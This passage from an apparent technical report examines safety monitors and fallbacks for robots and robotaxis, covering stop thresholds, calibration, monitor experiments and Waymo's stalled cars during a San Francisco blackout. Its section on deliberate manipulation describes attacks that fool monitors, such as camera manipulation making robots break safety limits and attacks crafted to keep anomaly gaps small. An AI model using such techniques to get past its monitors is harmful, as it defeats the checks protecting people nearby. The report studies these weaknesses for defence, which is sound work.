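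People move, which makes the calculation harder. To guarantee that the car can always stop for someone who steps off the kerb when it is one metre away, the designer would have to limit its speed as it passes them to about 2 metres per second, a slow jog, assuming the same brakes and delay. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) argues that worst-case methods become too conservative for machines in complicated surroundings. It proposes proving instead that the average probability of failure is below a stated limit, and cites the aviation target of one in a billion per flight hour. That is more practical for a city street, but the result depends on whether the assumed mix of situations resembles the real one.

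### The cost of stopping and of not stopping

Mechanics alone cannot determine when to stop if the hazard is uncertain. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. C_false is the harm from stopping when there is no hazard, such as a delay or a rear-end collision. C_miss is the harm that stopping would prevent when the hazard is real, minus any harm the stop itself would cause.

Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Stopping is better when the first is larger:

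p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false stop causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed stop causes a loss of 1,000, the machine should stop when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it might be on a motorway, and a false stop causes a loss of 50, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a trigger that suits a robot on a wide pavement could be a bad choice for a car in fast traffic.

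C_miss also changes as the hazard gets closer. A stop that begins too late to prevent a collision may still make it less severe. If a false stop does 1 unit of harm and a late stop would prevent 100 units instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to about 1%. If stopping would do more harm than carrying on even when the hazard is real, C_miss is negative and the machine needs a different fallback.

A machine can often do something gentler than stop. Suppose that slowing down loses 0.2 units when there is no hazard and prevents 600 of the 1,000 units of harm when there is one. If we compare each pair of options in the same way as before, the machine should slow down when the probability of a hazard is above about 0.03% and stop when it is above about 0.2%. The gentler option doubles the threshold for a full stop from 0.1% because slowing down already prevents much of the harm.

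The formula requires somebody to assign a value to an injury, and people will disagree about it. An operator loses money when a delivery is late, but a pedestrian bears much of the harm of a missed stop, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to set the threshold too high. Regulators can correct for this by directly limiting the rate of missed stops.

Hobbs and colleagues compare two machines with opposite priorities. A lift door can reopen many times when nobody is there, since people can take the stairs, but it must not miss a person in the doorway. Auto GCAS must rarely interrupt a pilot. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, partly because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. C_false should therefore include the protection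 people lose when they disable a system that annoys them.

### Why most stops may be false

A very accurate monitor can still produce mostly false stops if hazards are rare. Suppose a robot meets an average of one hazard per 10,000 hours of operation, and its monitor detects 99% of hazards but raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours, the robot makes about 100 false stops and one real one, so only about 1% of its stops are real.

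Better detection would hardly change that figure, because even a monitor that never missed a hazard would make 100 false stops for each real one. To make half the stops real, the designer would have to cut false alarms to about one every 10,000 hours.

Whether the original monitor is worth having depends on how much harm a false stop does. Using the values from the previous example, if each false stop does 1 unit of harm, the 100 false stops do 100 units and the real stops prevent about 990. If each does 50 units, the false stops do 5,000 units of harm while the real stops still prevent about 990, so the monitor does more harm than good. The 1% chance that an alarm is real is above the 0.1% threshold for the first case but below the 4.8% threshold for the second.

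Laboratory tests can make alarms look far more trustworthy, because researchers need plenty of failures to study. Suppose half of the test runs contain a hazard and the other half last an hour without one. If a monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises false alarms in 1% of the normal runs, 99% of its alarms will be real. This monitor is about as accurate as the one on the pavement, but hazards are more frequent in the tests. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bound on the probability that an alarm is real, alongside the usual error rates. An operator should recalculate such a figure with the real site's hazard rate before using it.

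### Conformal calibration

The cost formula requires a probability, but many learned monitors produce only a score that rises as the situation looks more like a failure. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of a hazard. Conformal calibration uses held-out data, which the developers did not use for training, to choose a score threshold that bounds an error rate.

Suppose a developer records 99 normal runs and notes the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to 5% of runs, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If a new normal run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds however the scores are distributed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime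 for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this use of the highest score as simple but conservative.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during the run. This helps when a robot's score normally rises at a particular moment, such as when its gripper touches an object. A constant threshold would have to be high enough to avoid a false alarm at that moment, so it might miss problems at times when the score is normally lower.

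A false-alarm limit of 5% per run still allows an average of one false stop a day for a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day. A limit of 0.1% would need at least 999 normal runs for calibration. Limiting false alarms also does not limit missed stops, since a monitor that never fires would meet any false-alarm limit. To limit both, developers also need examples of failures and a record of when each one began. Podolinsky and colleagues use such data to calibrate both error rates together, and count a detection as a success only if the alarm comes no later than the failure.

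All of this assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the order of the runs carries no information, so nobody could pick out the new run by its statistics. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary changes that break it: a different environment, a different way of operating the robot, worn hardware, and sensors that drift. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also limits its guarantee to cases without such a shift. If a developer calibrates the pavement robot in June, the low November sun may push the scores of normal runs above the threshold, or those of dangerous runs below it.

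Careful calibration can make the bounds more reliable, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested their method on unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate met their target in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the other methods they tested.

An attacker can deliberately violate the assumption. Once the threshold is fixed, an attacker who can experiment with the monitor can search for an input that misleads the robot while keeping the score low, or one that raises the score and forces a stop. The ranking argument does not apply to such an input, because it is not a random draw from the conditions the developer sampled. Recalibrating on recent data can help when conditions change slowly with the seasons, but it may make matters worse if the attacker supplied some of the data.

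### Combining monitors

A designer with two monitors can stop the machine when either one fires or only when both do. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of hazards and raises one false alarm per 100 hours, and their errors are independent. Stopping on either alarm cuts missed hazards from 1% to 0.01% but roughly doubles false stops. Requiring both alarms makes false stops very rare but raises missed hazards to about 2%.

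The 0.01% figure depends heavily on the two monitors missing hazards independently. If 0.2% of hazards involve glare that blinds both monitors, and each monitor still misses 1% overall, a machine that stops on either alarm will miss about 0.21% of hazards, roughly 20 times as many. A third monitor using the same camera would barely help.

Shared weaknesses can be hard to find. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant parts may depend on the same software, communication link, calibration or power supply. Learned components can also share training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of a machine's actions, warn that shared data and internal representations can make a combined model fail in several roles at once. ASTM suggests monitors that use different methods and inputs. For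 the pavement robot, the ultrasonic sensor adds more protection than a second neural network trained on the same pictures would.

Monitors can also trigger incompatible responses. One may command a drone to climb to avoid the ground while another commands it to descend to avoid an aircraft. ASTM requires an arbitrator that chooses a single response. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, but the aircraft may break a less important limit as a result. For example, a drone avoiding the ground might leave its permitted airspace.

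Some monitors exist to prevent a manoeuvre. For example, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing, during aerial refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed. Each exception could cause a missed stop, so the designer has to show that it prevents more harm than it allows.

### Latching

A latched trigger keeps the machine in its fallback or safe state until someone or something clears it. An unlatched trigger returns control as soon as the alarm ends. If sunlight flickering through a row of trees keeps setting off the alarm, a robot with an unlatched trigger may stop and start every few seconds, which wears out the brakes and confuses people nearby. Engineers call this chattering, and ASTM advises designers to prevent it.

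One remedy is to use separate thresholds for stopping and restarting. A robot might stop when it can see less than 10 metres ahead but restart only after it has seen at least 15 metres ahead for 30 seconds. Auto GCAS uses a temporary latch, which holds the recovery until the aircraft is on a path clear of the terrain and then returns control to the pilot. That suits an aircraft, since it can't wait in mid-air for an inspection. A robot with a possible brake fault should stay latched until someone has examined it, because a good reading after a restart may mean only that the fault is intermittent.

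Latching can still allow the machine to move. F3269 allows the monitor to switch between recovery functions, so a robot that has stopped on a road crossing could move slowly to the kerb under its backup controller while the learned controller stays locked out. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, because repeated attempts can add wear, delay and unwanted contact.

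### The five-item specification

The table applies the five-item specification from the same framework, published in July 2026, to a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The values are illustrative:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The camera system can recognise a person at least 30 metres ahead |
| Signal and update rate | Estimated recognition distance, ten times a second |
| Threshold | Three successive estimates below 30 metres |
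| Response and deadline | Brake to a stop in the lane, with full braking no more than 0.6 seconds after the view deteriorates |
| Responsible authority | A remote operator confirms the cause and decides whether the car may continue |

The entries have to agree with one another. The three estimates take up to 0.3 seconds, and the braking system needs up to another 0.3. The car travels 9 metres in that time and 18.75 while braking, about 28 metres in total. So if the view vanishes completely, the car can stop before reaching a stationary person who was just too far away to recognise. If an engineer later changed the threshold to six estimates, the car would need over 32 metres and the assumption would no longer be adequate.

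The framework also calls for a plan for when the monitor itself fails. If the estimates stop arriving, the car should not assume that conditions are safe. Gradual changes need attention too, because a car that slows for poor visibility twice a week in spring and ten times a week in autumn may be losing its safety margin, even if every slowdown works as intended.

### A simple monitor or a learned one

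The first argument for a simple, independent monitor is that only a small part of the system has to be correct for the safety argument to hold. *Certified Control* calls this part the trusted base. A rule that compares distance with stopping distance takes a few lines of code, and engineers can analyse it completely. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend the Simplex architecture for machines run by large general-purpose models, with a backup that gives up performance for predictability, for example by hovering, braking or moving at restricted speed.

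Supporters of learned monitors reply that a simple rule covers only the hazards that somebody could write down. In an example from He and colleagues, a household robot could start a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave oven, even while keeping a safe distance from every person and obstacle. A learned monitor can also detect trouble earlier. Podolinsky and colleagues built one that reads the internal signals of the robot's model and predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which can help in choosing a response.

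Relying on those internal signals is also a weakness. If the robot's model has misclassified the metal bowl as ceramic, a monitor using the same signals may repeat the error. The reliability of the monitor's threshold also depends on the quality of its test data. Zheng and colleagues stress that a calibrated threshold provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

However, the simple monitor may also depend on a learned model. A rule about the distance to a person requires that person's location, which on a street often comes from a neural network. Zheng and colleagues warn that if the perception system misses a pedestrian, all the reasoning that follows may be formally correct but based on a false picture of the world. A separate radar or ultrasonic sensor reduces this problem for solid obstacles, but it cannot distinguish a child from a litter bin.

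*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that learned components can have a larger role without weakening the proof. The backup can be a neural network that sometimes proposes unsafe commands, because the system checks the backup's proposals while running. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. This is a good argument for learned backups but a weaker one for learned monitors, because the guarantee comes from the check.

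The two kinds of monitor can work together if the learned one can slow or stop the machine, or tighten its limits, but never cancel a stop that the simple one has triggered. If the learned monitor missed a hazard, the simple protection would still be intact, and a mistaken alarm would cause a false stop. The base-rate calculation still applies to those extra stops, so a learned monitor that fires often should usually slow the machine rather than halt it. For hazards the simple monitor cannot detect, like the metal bowl, no proof is available and designers have to rely on experiments.

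## Experiments with monitors and fallbacks

A monitor protects people only if its alarm comes in time and the fallback then works. Experiments on robots with learned controllers often test only one of these conditions. To find out whether an alarm was right, researchers usually let the robot carry on and see whether it fails, so the fallback never runs. Experiments on fallbacks may assume that a monitor has raised the alarm.

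### A humanoid about to fall

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor and a fallback together in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. They trained the monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. It predicts whether the fallback, a separate balancing controller, could bring the robot to a stable, upright standstill within three seconds if it took over now. The states from which this works form the robot's recoverable set. There is no simple formula for the boundary of this set, as there is for a braking car.

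The monitor therefore has to learn the boundary from simulated falls and recoveries, and ordinary walking rarely comes near it. The researchers couldn't just place the simulated robot in random poses either. A small error can leave a foot inside the floor, and the simulator then produces meaningless forces. They used a loop instead:

1. Run the balancing controller from ordinary standing and walking states and record how well it recovers.
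2. Train the monitor to predict the outcome and to estimate how unfamiliar a state is.
3. Train an "explorer" that pushes the robot and shifts its hips to reach unfamiliar states, while avoiding those that are clearly hopeless.
4. Run the balancing controller from the new states, add the results to the data and repeat.

The loop ran for 30 rounds in about six hours. Over those rounds, the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognised in a test with hard pushes rose from 67% to 89%. Of the states it classed as recoverable, about 94% were. The other 6% could become missed stops if the robot switched controllers exactly at the predicted boundary, so the switching rule leaves a margin. A score below zero means that the monitor predicts a recovery, but the balancing controller takes over once the score rises above −0.2. It also takes over when the measure of unfamiliarity exceeds 0.2,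 whatever the score. In either case, it keeps control until the robot stands still.

To test the rule, the researchers made the simulated robot walk at varying speeds and pushed its pelvis, torso or foot, with 4,096 runs at each level of severity. They used a normal walking controller and one that they had degraded with sensor noise and blackouts:

| Walking controller and longest push | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Runs with a takeover |
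|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, 0.15 seconds | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Normal, 0.30 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded, no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, 0.30 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor raised no false alarms when the normal controller walked undisturbed, while a monitor trained with an earlier method triggered in more than 86% of harmless states. Under the hardest pushes, the new monitor cut falls from about 500 to 366, but the balancing controller took over in about 830 runs, or roughly six for each fall prevented. Some of those takeovers must have been unnecessary, since only about 500 runs ended in a fall without the monitor. With the degraded controller, the monitor prevented many more falls but interrupted more than 90% of runs. That might suit a developer testing an unfinished controller, but not a warehouse that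 needs the robot to carry boxes.

The monitor predicted all the remaining falls, so better detection alone would not have prevented them. Either the balancing controller was too weak or it took over too late. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these falls to the large random variations in their simulation and expect a real robot to fall less often. They demonstrated the monitor on a physical G1 but reported no fall rates for it, so this expectation is untested.

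Under the hardest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a high-confidence prediction of failure (a score of at least 0.9) and the torso hitting the ground. The balancing controller takes over at a much lower score, −0.2, so the 0.58 seconds is the time left once a fall looks almost certain, not the time available for regaining balance. A robot might use that time to fall less harmfully, but the experiment did not include such a manoeuvre, and the average doesn't show how short the shortest warnings were.

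### Erratic movements and stalled tasks

Failure is harder to define for a robot arm that has to close a box. The arm might knock the box over, push in the wrong place or stop halfway, and no single signal covers all of these. Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024 and described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses separate detectors for erratic movement and lack of progress.

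Many learned controllers plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. The detector for erratic movement adds up the differences between the overlapping parts and detects a problem when the total crosses a threshold. This can happen if the controller keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. To detect a lack of progress, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes in images and text. The model receives a description of the task and a video of the attempt so far, and assesses whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, took an average of 14 seconds to answer. That is too slow to prevent a collision, but acceptable when a robot is moving smoothly but putting a cup in the wrong place.

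The two detectors caught different failures. In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the movement detector alone caught 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. When given a single image instead of video, the model classed every successful run in the box-closing test as a failure.

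The same test exposed a weakness in monitors that detect unfamiliar images. The researchers gave the robot boxes of new sizes and shapes, and it still closed 41% of them. Three monitors that measured how much the scene differed from earlier successful runs flagged all of these successes. The movement detector flagged only 7% of the successes and caught 99% of the failures. An unfamiliar input is a reason for caution, but a robot that stops for every unfamiliar box would be of little use in a warehouse.

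On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failed runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful ones. These samples are so small that a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all 10 in about one of every 18 such experiments. The average detection time was 9.6 seconds, measured from the start of the run rather than from when something went wrong. The experiments tested only detection, not a fallback.

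*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor of the same name for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. These models' success rates drop from as high as 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on tasks they weren't trained on. Because collecting training data for the monitor on every new task would be impractical, SAFE uses the internal signals in the model's last layer, where failed attempts at different tasks look alike. A small network converts these signals into a failure score. The researchers trained it on whole runs labeled as successes or failures, without marking when each failure began.

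In simulation, on tasks it had not seen, SAFE gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best rival method reached about 74%. SAFE's advantage is modest, but the method adds less than a millisecond of computing time. Sentinel's movement detector needs many alternative plans at each step. Generating ten made two of the robot models about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, so the SAFE researchers did not try this detector on their real arm. In simulation, they also gave it only ten plans, whereas its inventors had used 256, which may explain part of its lower score.

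The 78% figure averages over every possible threshold, so it does not give the detection rate or false-alarm rate at any particular threshold. *SAFE* plots accuracy at different thresholds against the time of the alarm. Some alarms may come before the moment a human viewer marked as the failure. After an alarm, the robot is supposed to abort the task or hand control to a person, but the experiments did not test either response.

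### From alarm to fallback

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses what a robot should do after a monitor such as SAFE raises an alarm. The paper's system, FORTRESS, assumes that the alarm has already been raised and works out where the robot should go. For instance, a drone that can't continue its route might land on a roof, provided the roof isn't on fire.

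Large AI models can recognise a burning roof but are too slow to run in an emergency, so FORTRESS runs them in advance. During normal flight, one model picks out possible landing places, which takes about six seconds, and another lists dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes between 4 and 16 seconds. After an alarm, FORTRESS compares descriptions of the surroundings with the list of dangers in about a hundredth of a second, then plans a path that avoids the places that match. Planning took 1.28 seconds on average on the drone's small computer. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 13 metres in that time unless it first stopped and hovered.

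The researchers tested how well the system recognised hazards in data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The system was meant to treat a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard. With the best of three text-comparison models, it recognised 82% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe descriptions. A slower reasoning model, o4-mini, queried on the spot, caught every hazard but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe descriptions.

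That 82% depends on the choice of text-comparison model. Another model recognised 97% of hazards in made-up descriptions of scenes at sea but only 59% on the construction site, so an engineer who chose it for its results at sea would have missed far more hazards on land than expected.

In simulated city flights, FORTRESS planned safe landings more successfully than two earlier methods. The researchers also flew it on a real drone, but the drone found its position with a motion-capture system, which a delivery drone would not have over a city. The experiments did not measure how often a monitor would start the fallback in time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of such methods, points out that FORTRESS accepts a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. A danger unlike any known failure could therefore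 pass as safe. The tested version also treats dangers as fixed circles and does not allow for wind or moving obstacles.

Simpler fallbacks can help too. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, gave a robot arm three responses to an anomaly, each used only if the anomaly persists after the one before. The arm first pauses for four or five seconds, then moves about two centimetres, and finally returns to a starting position similar to those from which it has succeeded before and tries again.

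The monitor compares each picture from a camera on the arm's wrist with 3,700 pictures from normal operation and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. In a test on 467 pictures, it caught 82% of the anomalies but also flagged about 28 of the 371 normal pictures, or 7.5%. Because it checks 15 pictures a second, that rate would mean about one false alarm every second if the errors were spread evenly. They probably come in clusters, since many occurred when the arm's movement blurred the picture.

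The researchers had the arm reach for a door handle after starting it from a bad position, or while they covered the camera with a hand or hid the handle behind an object. The arm failed in all 20 runs without the monitor and recovery steps, and succeeded in 15 with them. Pausing solved the problem in 3 of 48 attempts, the small movement in 3 of 45 and the restart in 9 of 42. Restarting had the highest success rate, but the robot tried it only after the other two had failed, so these numbers don't measure how well it would work as the first response. The arm also paused for an average of about ten seconds per run, and most of the pauses achieved nothing.

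The benefit was much less clear on another task. A robot with a general-purpose controller had to put an apple-like object in a bowl while people covered the camera or moved, shook or overturned the bowl. It succeeded in 12 of 25 runs without recovery and in 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with nobody interfering, it succeeded in only 14 of 25, often because it let go of the object too early, a problem that a better fallback can't do much to fix. The interference also ended by itself after five to eight seconds, which favours any method that waits and tries again.

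Both tasks measured whether the robot finished the job, not whether it did so safely. Some door-handle runs ended with the arm hitting the handle because the camera-based monitor did not detect the collision. If a person's hand is covering the camera, even a two-centimetre movement could be unsafe. To work near people, a robot of this kind would also need a force sensor and a rule that keeps it still until the person has moved away.

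### Deliberate manipulation

Monitors built for natural anomalies can also catch deliberate interference that has the same visible effect. The door-handle monitor raised the alarm when a hand covered the camera, without any information about why the hand was there. The humanoid's monitor uses the robot's posture and movement, so it should respond the same way whether somebody stumbles into the robot or shoves it on purpose.

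Attacks that make a dangerous situation look normal are harder to detect. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) manipulated the camera input of learned robot controllers and made the robots break safety limits in 50% to 67% of tests, depending on the type of violation. The limits covered distance to a person, speed and forbidden contact, and were based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The attacked robots moved smoothly, and each action was consistent with the one before. A detector that looks for erratic plans, like Sentinel's, might therefore miss these attacks, although this would need a direct test.

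Evidence from other control systems also suggests that a monitor can miss a deliberate attack. Many monitors compare the predictions of a machine's model with its sensor readings and raise an alarm if the gap is too large. Wang and colleagues describe research in which a learned attack distorted a machine's estimate of its own state while keeping that gap small. Building the attack required detailed knowledge of the estimator, which a stranger may not have. They also describe an attack that changed simulated robots' actions while leaving the model's predictions nearly the same. The robots failed at their tasks, but the experiment did not include an independent monitor, so it does not show that one would have missed the attack.

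The experiments on the humanoid, Sentinel, SAFE, FORTRESS and staged recovery used ordinary failures, unfamiliar scenes or crude physical interference, rather than attacks designed to fool the monitor. Their detection rates therefore do not measure how well the monitors would perform against such an attack. SAFE may be especially vulnerable because it reads the internal signals of the same model that would receive the manipulated picture.

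### What a test should measure

The five systems are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things:

| System | Detection | False alarms | Time reported | Fallback tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid monitor | All falls in simulation | None in undisturbed walking | 0.58 seconds from a near-certain prediction to impact | Yes, in simulation |
| Sentinel | 10 of 10 failures on a real robot | 1 of 10 successful runs | 9.6 seconds from the start of the run | No |
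| SAFE | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Less than 1 millisecond of extra computing | No |
| FORTRESS | 82% of hazards near a real robot | 2% of safe descriptions | 1.28 seconds to plan a path | Yes, but without testing the alarm |
| Staged recovery | 82% of anomalous pictures | About 7.5% of normal pictures | About 0.07 seconds per picture | Yes, on real robots |

In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend timing detection, intervention and recovery separately. Detection time runs from the start of the hazard, as judged by a person or system other than the monitor, to the first alarm that the system can act on. Intervention time runs from that alarm until the stop, fallback or human takeover has an effect. Recovery time runs from when the machine enters an unsafe or degraded condition until it is back in a safe state and an allowed mode of operation.

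These times matter only in relation to a deadline. Suppose a robot will hit somebody two seconds after a hazard appears, and its brakes need 0.8 seconds to stop it. An alarm after one second leaves 0.2 seconds to spare, but an alarm after 1.5 seconds is too late. A test that counts any alarm before the collision as a success would count both as successes. The survey recommends that researchers report the last moment at which an intervention could still work and any harm before the alarm.

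The survey also recommends counting missed alarms, failed handovers, unnecessary interventions and cases where no fallback was available. A handover can fail because a remote operator does not respond or because the backup controller needs a sensor that has just broken. Testers can provoke such problems by delaying an alarm, switching off the monitor or making the backup unavailable. The humanoid experiment counts takeovers as well as falls, which is more informative than a fall rate alone, but it does not include a backup that fails to start.

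Researchers should report false alarms per hour of operation, or per some similar measure of use. A monitor that falsely flags 1% of runs would raise a false alarm about every 100 minutes if each run lasts a minute, but about every 100 hours if each lasts an hour. Researchers should also report how much work the robot still gets done, because a robot could avoid collisions by stopping at the start of every task.

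A recovery should count only if the robot returns to a defined safe state within a time limit set in advance. In their survey, Wang and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the runs that timed out, since leaving them out would make the fallback look better than it is. They also recommend keeping separate results for normal operation, natural changes in conditions, rare hazards and deliberate attacks. If an attack succeeds in half of all attempts, that doesn't mean the robot will cause harm in half of its working hours. They present these as recommendations rather than an established standard.

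### What laboratory tests cannot show

Laboratory tests are too short to establish that a serious failure is rare. The limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. To support that limit with 95% confidence by testing alone, a robot would have to run for about three million hours without such a failure. That is about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot, or about four months for a fleet of 1,000. Simulation can run faster than real time, but it covers only the hazards that somebody has programmed into it.

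The same limit applies to false alarms. If each undisturbed walk in the humanoid test lasted ten seconds, the 4,096 runs would add up to about 11 hours. A monitor that raised a false alarm every four hours on average would have about a 6% chance of raising none in that time. The result is good evidence that the monitor does not interrupt normal walking every few minutes, but weak evidence about how many false alarms it would raise in a month of warehouse work.

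Long deployment also changes the machine and the people around it. Joints wear, cameras get dirty and engineers install new software. Workers learn what makes the robot stop and may walk closer to it because they trust it to stop. According to Wang and colleagues, most studies test a single detector, controller switch or software release, and there is little evidence about what happens over repeated updates. They recommend running the old and new versions on the same test cases before a release, including failures that engineers have already fixed. If the new version does worse, the operator should be able to restore the whole earlier combination of model, monitor, thresholds and backup. Restoring only the model might leave it with a threshold calibrated for the newer one.

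A test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks, but it may reveal little about resistance to an adversary who watches the robot's response and tries something else. Researchers can make the test harder by having a separate team study the monitor and revise its attacks after each attempt. They should report how much the team knew, how many attempts it made and how often the robot reached a safe state in time. Even then, a low rate of successful attacks could mean that the monitor is good or that the team needed more time.

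## What deployed fleets show about false, missed and provoked stops

Driverless taxis have been on the road long enough to reveal failures that a laboratory test would probably miss. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is five million hours, more than the three million needed to support the limit for performance level d. But Waymo changed its software during that time, so no single version has driven that many hours.

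### Stops that block the road

A robotaxi that cannot work out what to do generally stops and asks for remote help, as self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman explained to Fortune (2025). Stopping may protect the passenger, but the car can also block a fire engine.

In August 2023, San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials took this problem to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Their slides for the meeting, *CPUC Status Conference* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023), covered how the cars affected emergency response and how quickly someone should clear a car that blocks a crew. The commission still allowed Waymo to start a commercial service in the city, with no limit on fleet size. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, applied for a rehearing, objecting that Waymo did not have to report data on the "large number of street interference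 incidents".

A much larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits at the junction until someone answers. In a filing with the commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

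The city noticed trouble earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, says the first firefighters at the substation, at 2:20 pm, had to move a Waymo that was blocking other crews. Later that afternoon, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a burning building. The city had sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area, and a dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the first message.

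The company and the city counted different things:

| What was counted on 20 December | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | 42, against 6 the Saturday before | SFMTA |
| Fire department operations affected | 3 | SFMTA |

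The average car made almost two of these long stops. There were over 1,500 stops in total, which SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly gave as the number of robotaxis that had stalled. SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Both 1,593 and 42 are unreliable as counts of obstructions. Waymo's figure includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting in a congested merge, and some of the cars that staff retrieved had parked out of the way of traffic. The city's figure is almost certainly too low, because its workers were busy with the emergency. Transit controllers told the agency about more blocked vehicles than anyone wrote down. The comparison with the previous Saturday is still informative because the reporting channels were the same, although people may report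 more during a citywide emergency.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 per 100 crossings. Most crossings therefore went smoothly, but the minority that didn't still caused serious trouble.

It is hard to say how many of the stops were false, because a brief pause at a dark junction is sensible but becomes more hazardous as traffic builds up behind the car. Smith, the law professor who proposed a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, applies the idea to these cars in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith argues that Level 3 may be a better classification than Level 4 if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

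### How one cause stops many cars

Operators can plan for cars that need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each request help once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute. Twenty assistants who each handle one request a minute will usually keep up. Then the power fails and 400 cars request help within five minutes. The assistants answer 100 requests in that time, leaving 300 cars standing in the road. The last car waits another 15 minutes, even if no others need help. These figures are illustrative. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026, but the article does not give the number on duty that evening.

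Answering requests in the order they arrive can also create more requests. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may clear a car to go while another robotaxi still stands in front of it, and the blocked car may then need help again. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone would, though he presents this as speculation about the industry rather than a finding about Waymo.

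A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, according to SFMTA, when Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text message. Suspending the service in December did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Waymo had let passengers finish their trips, and a car waiting at a junction stayed there until somebody dealt with it.

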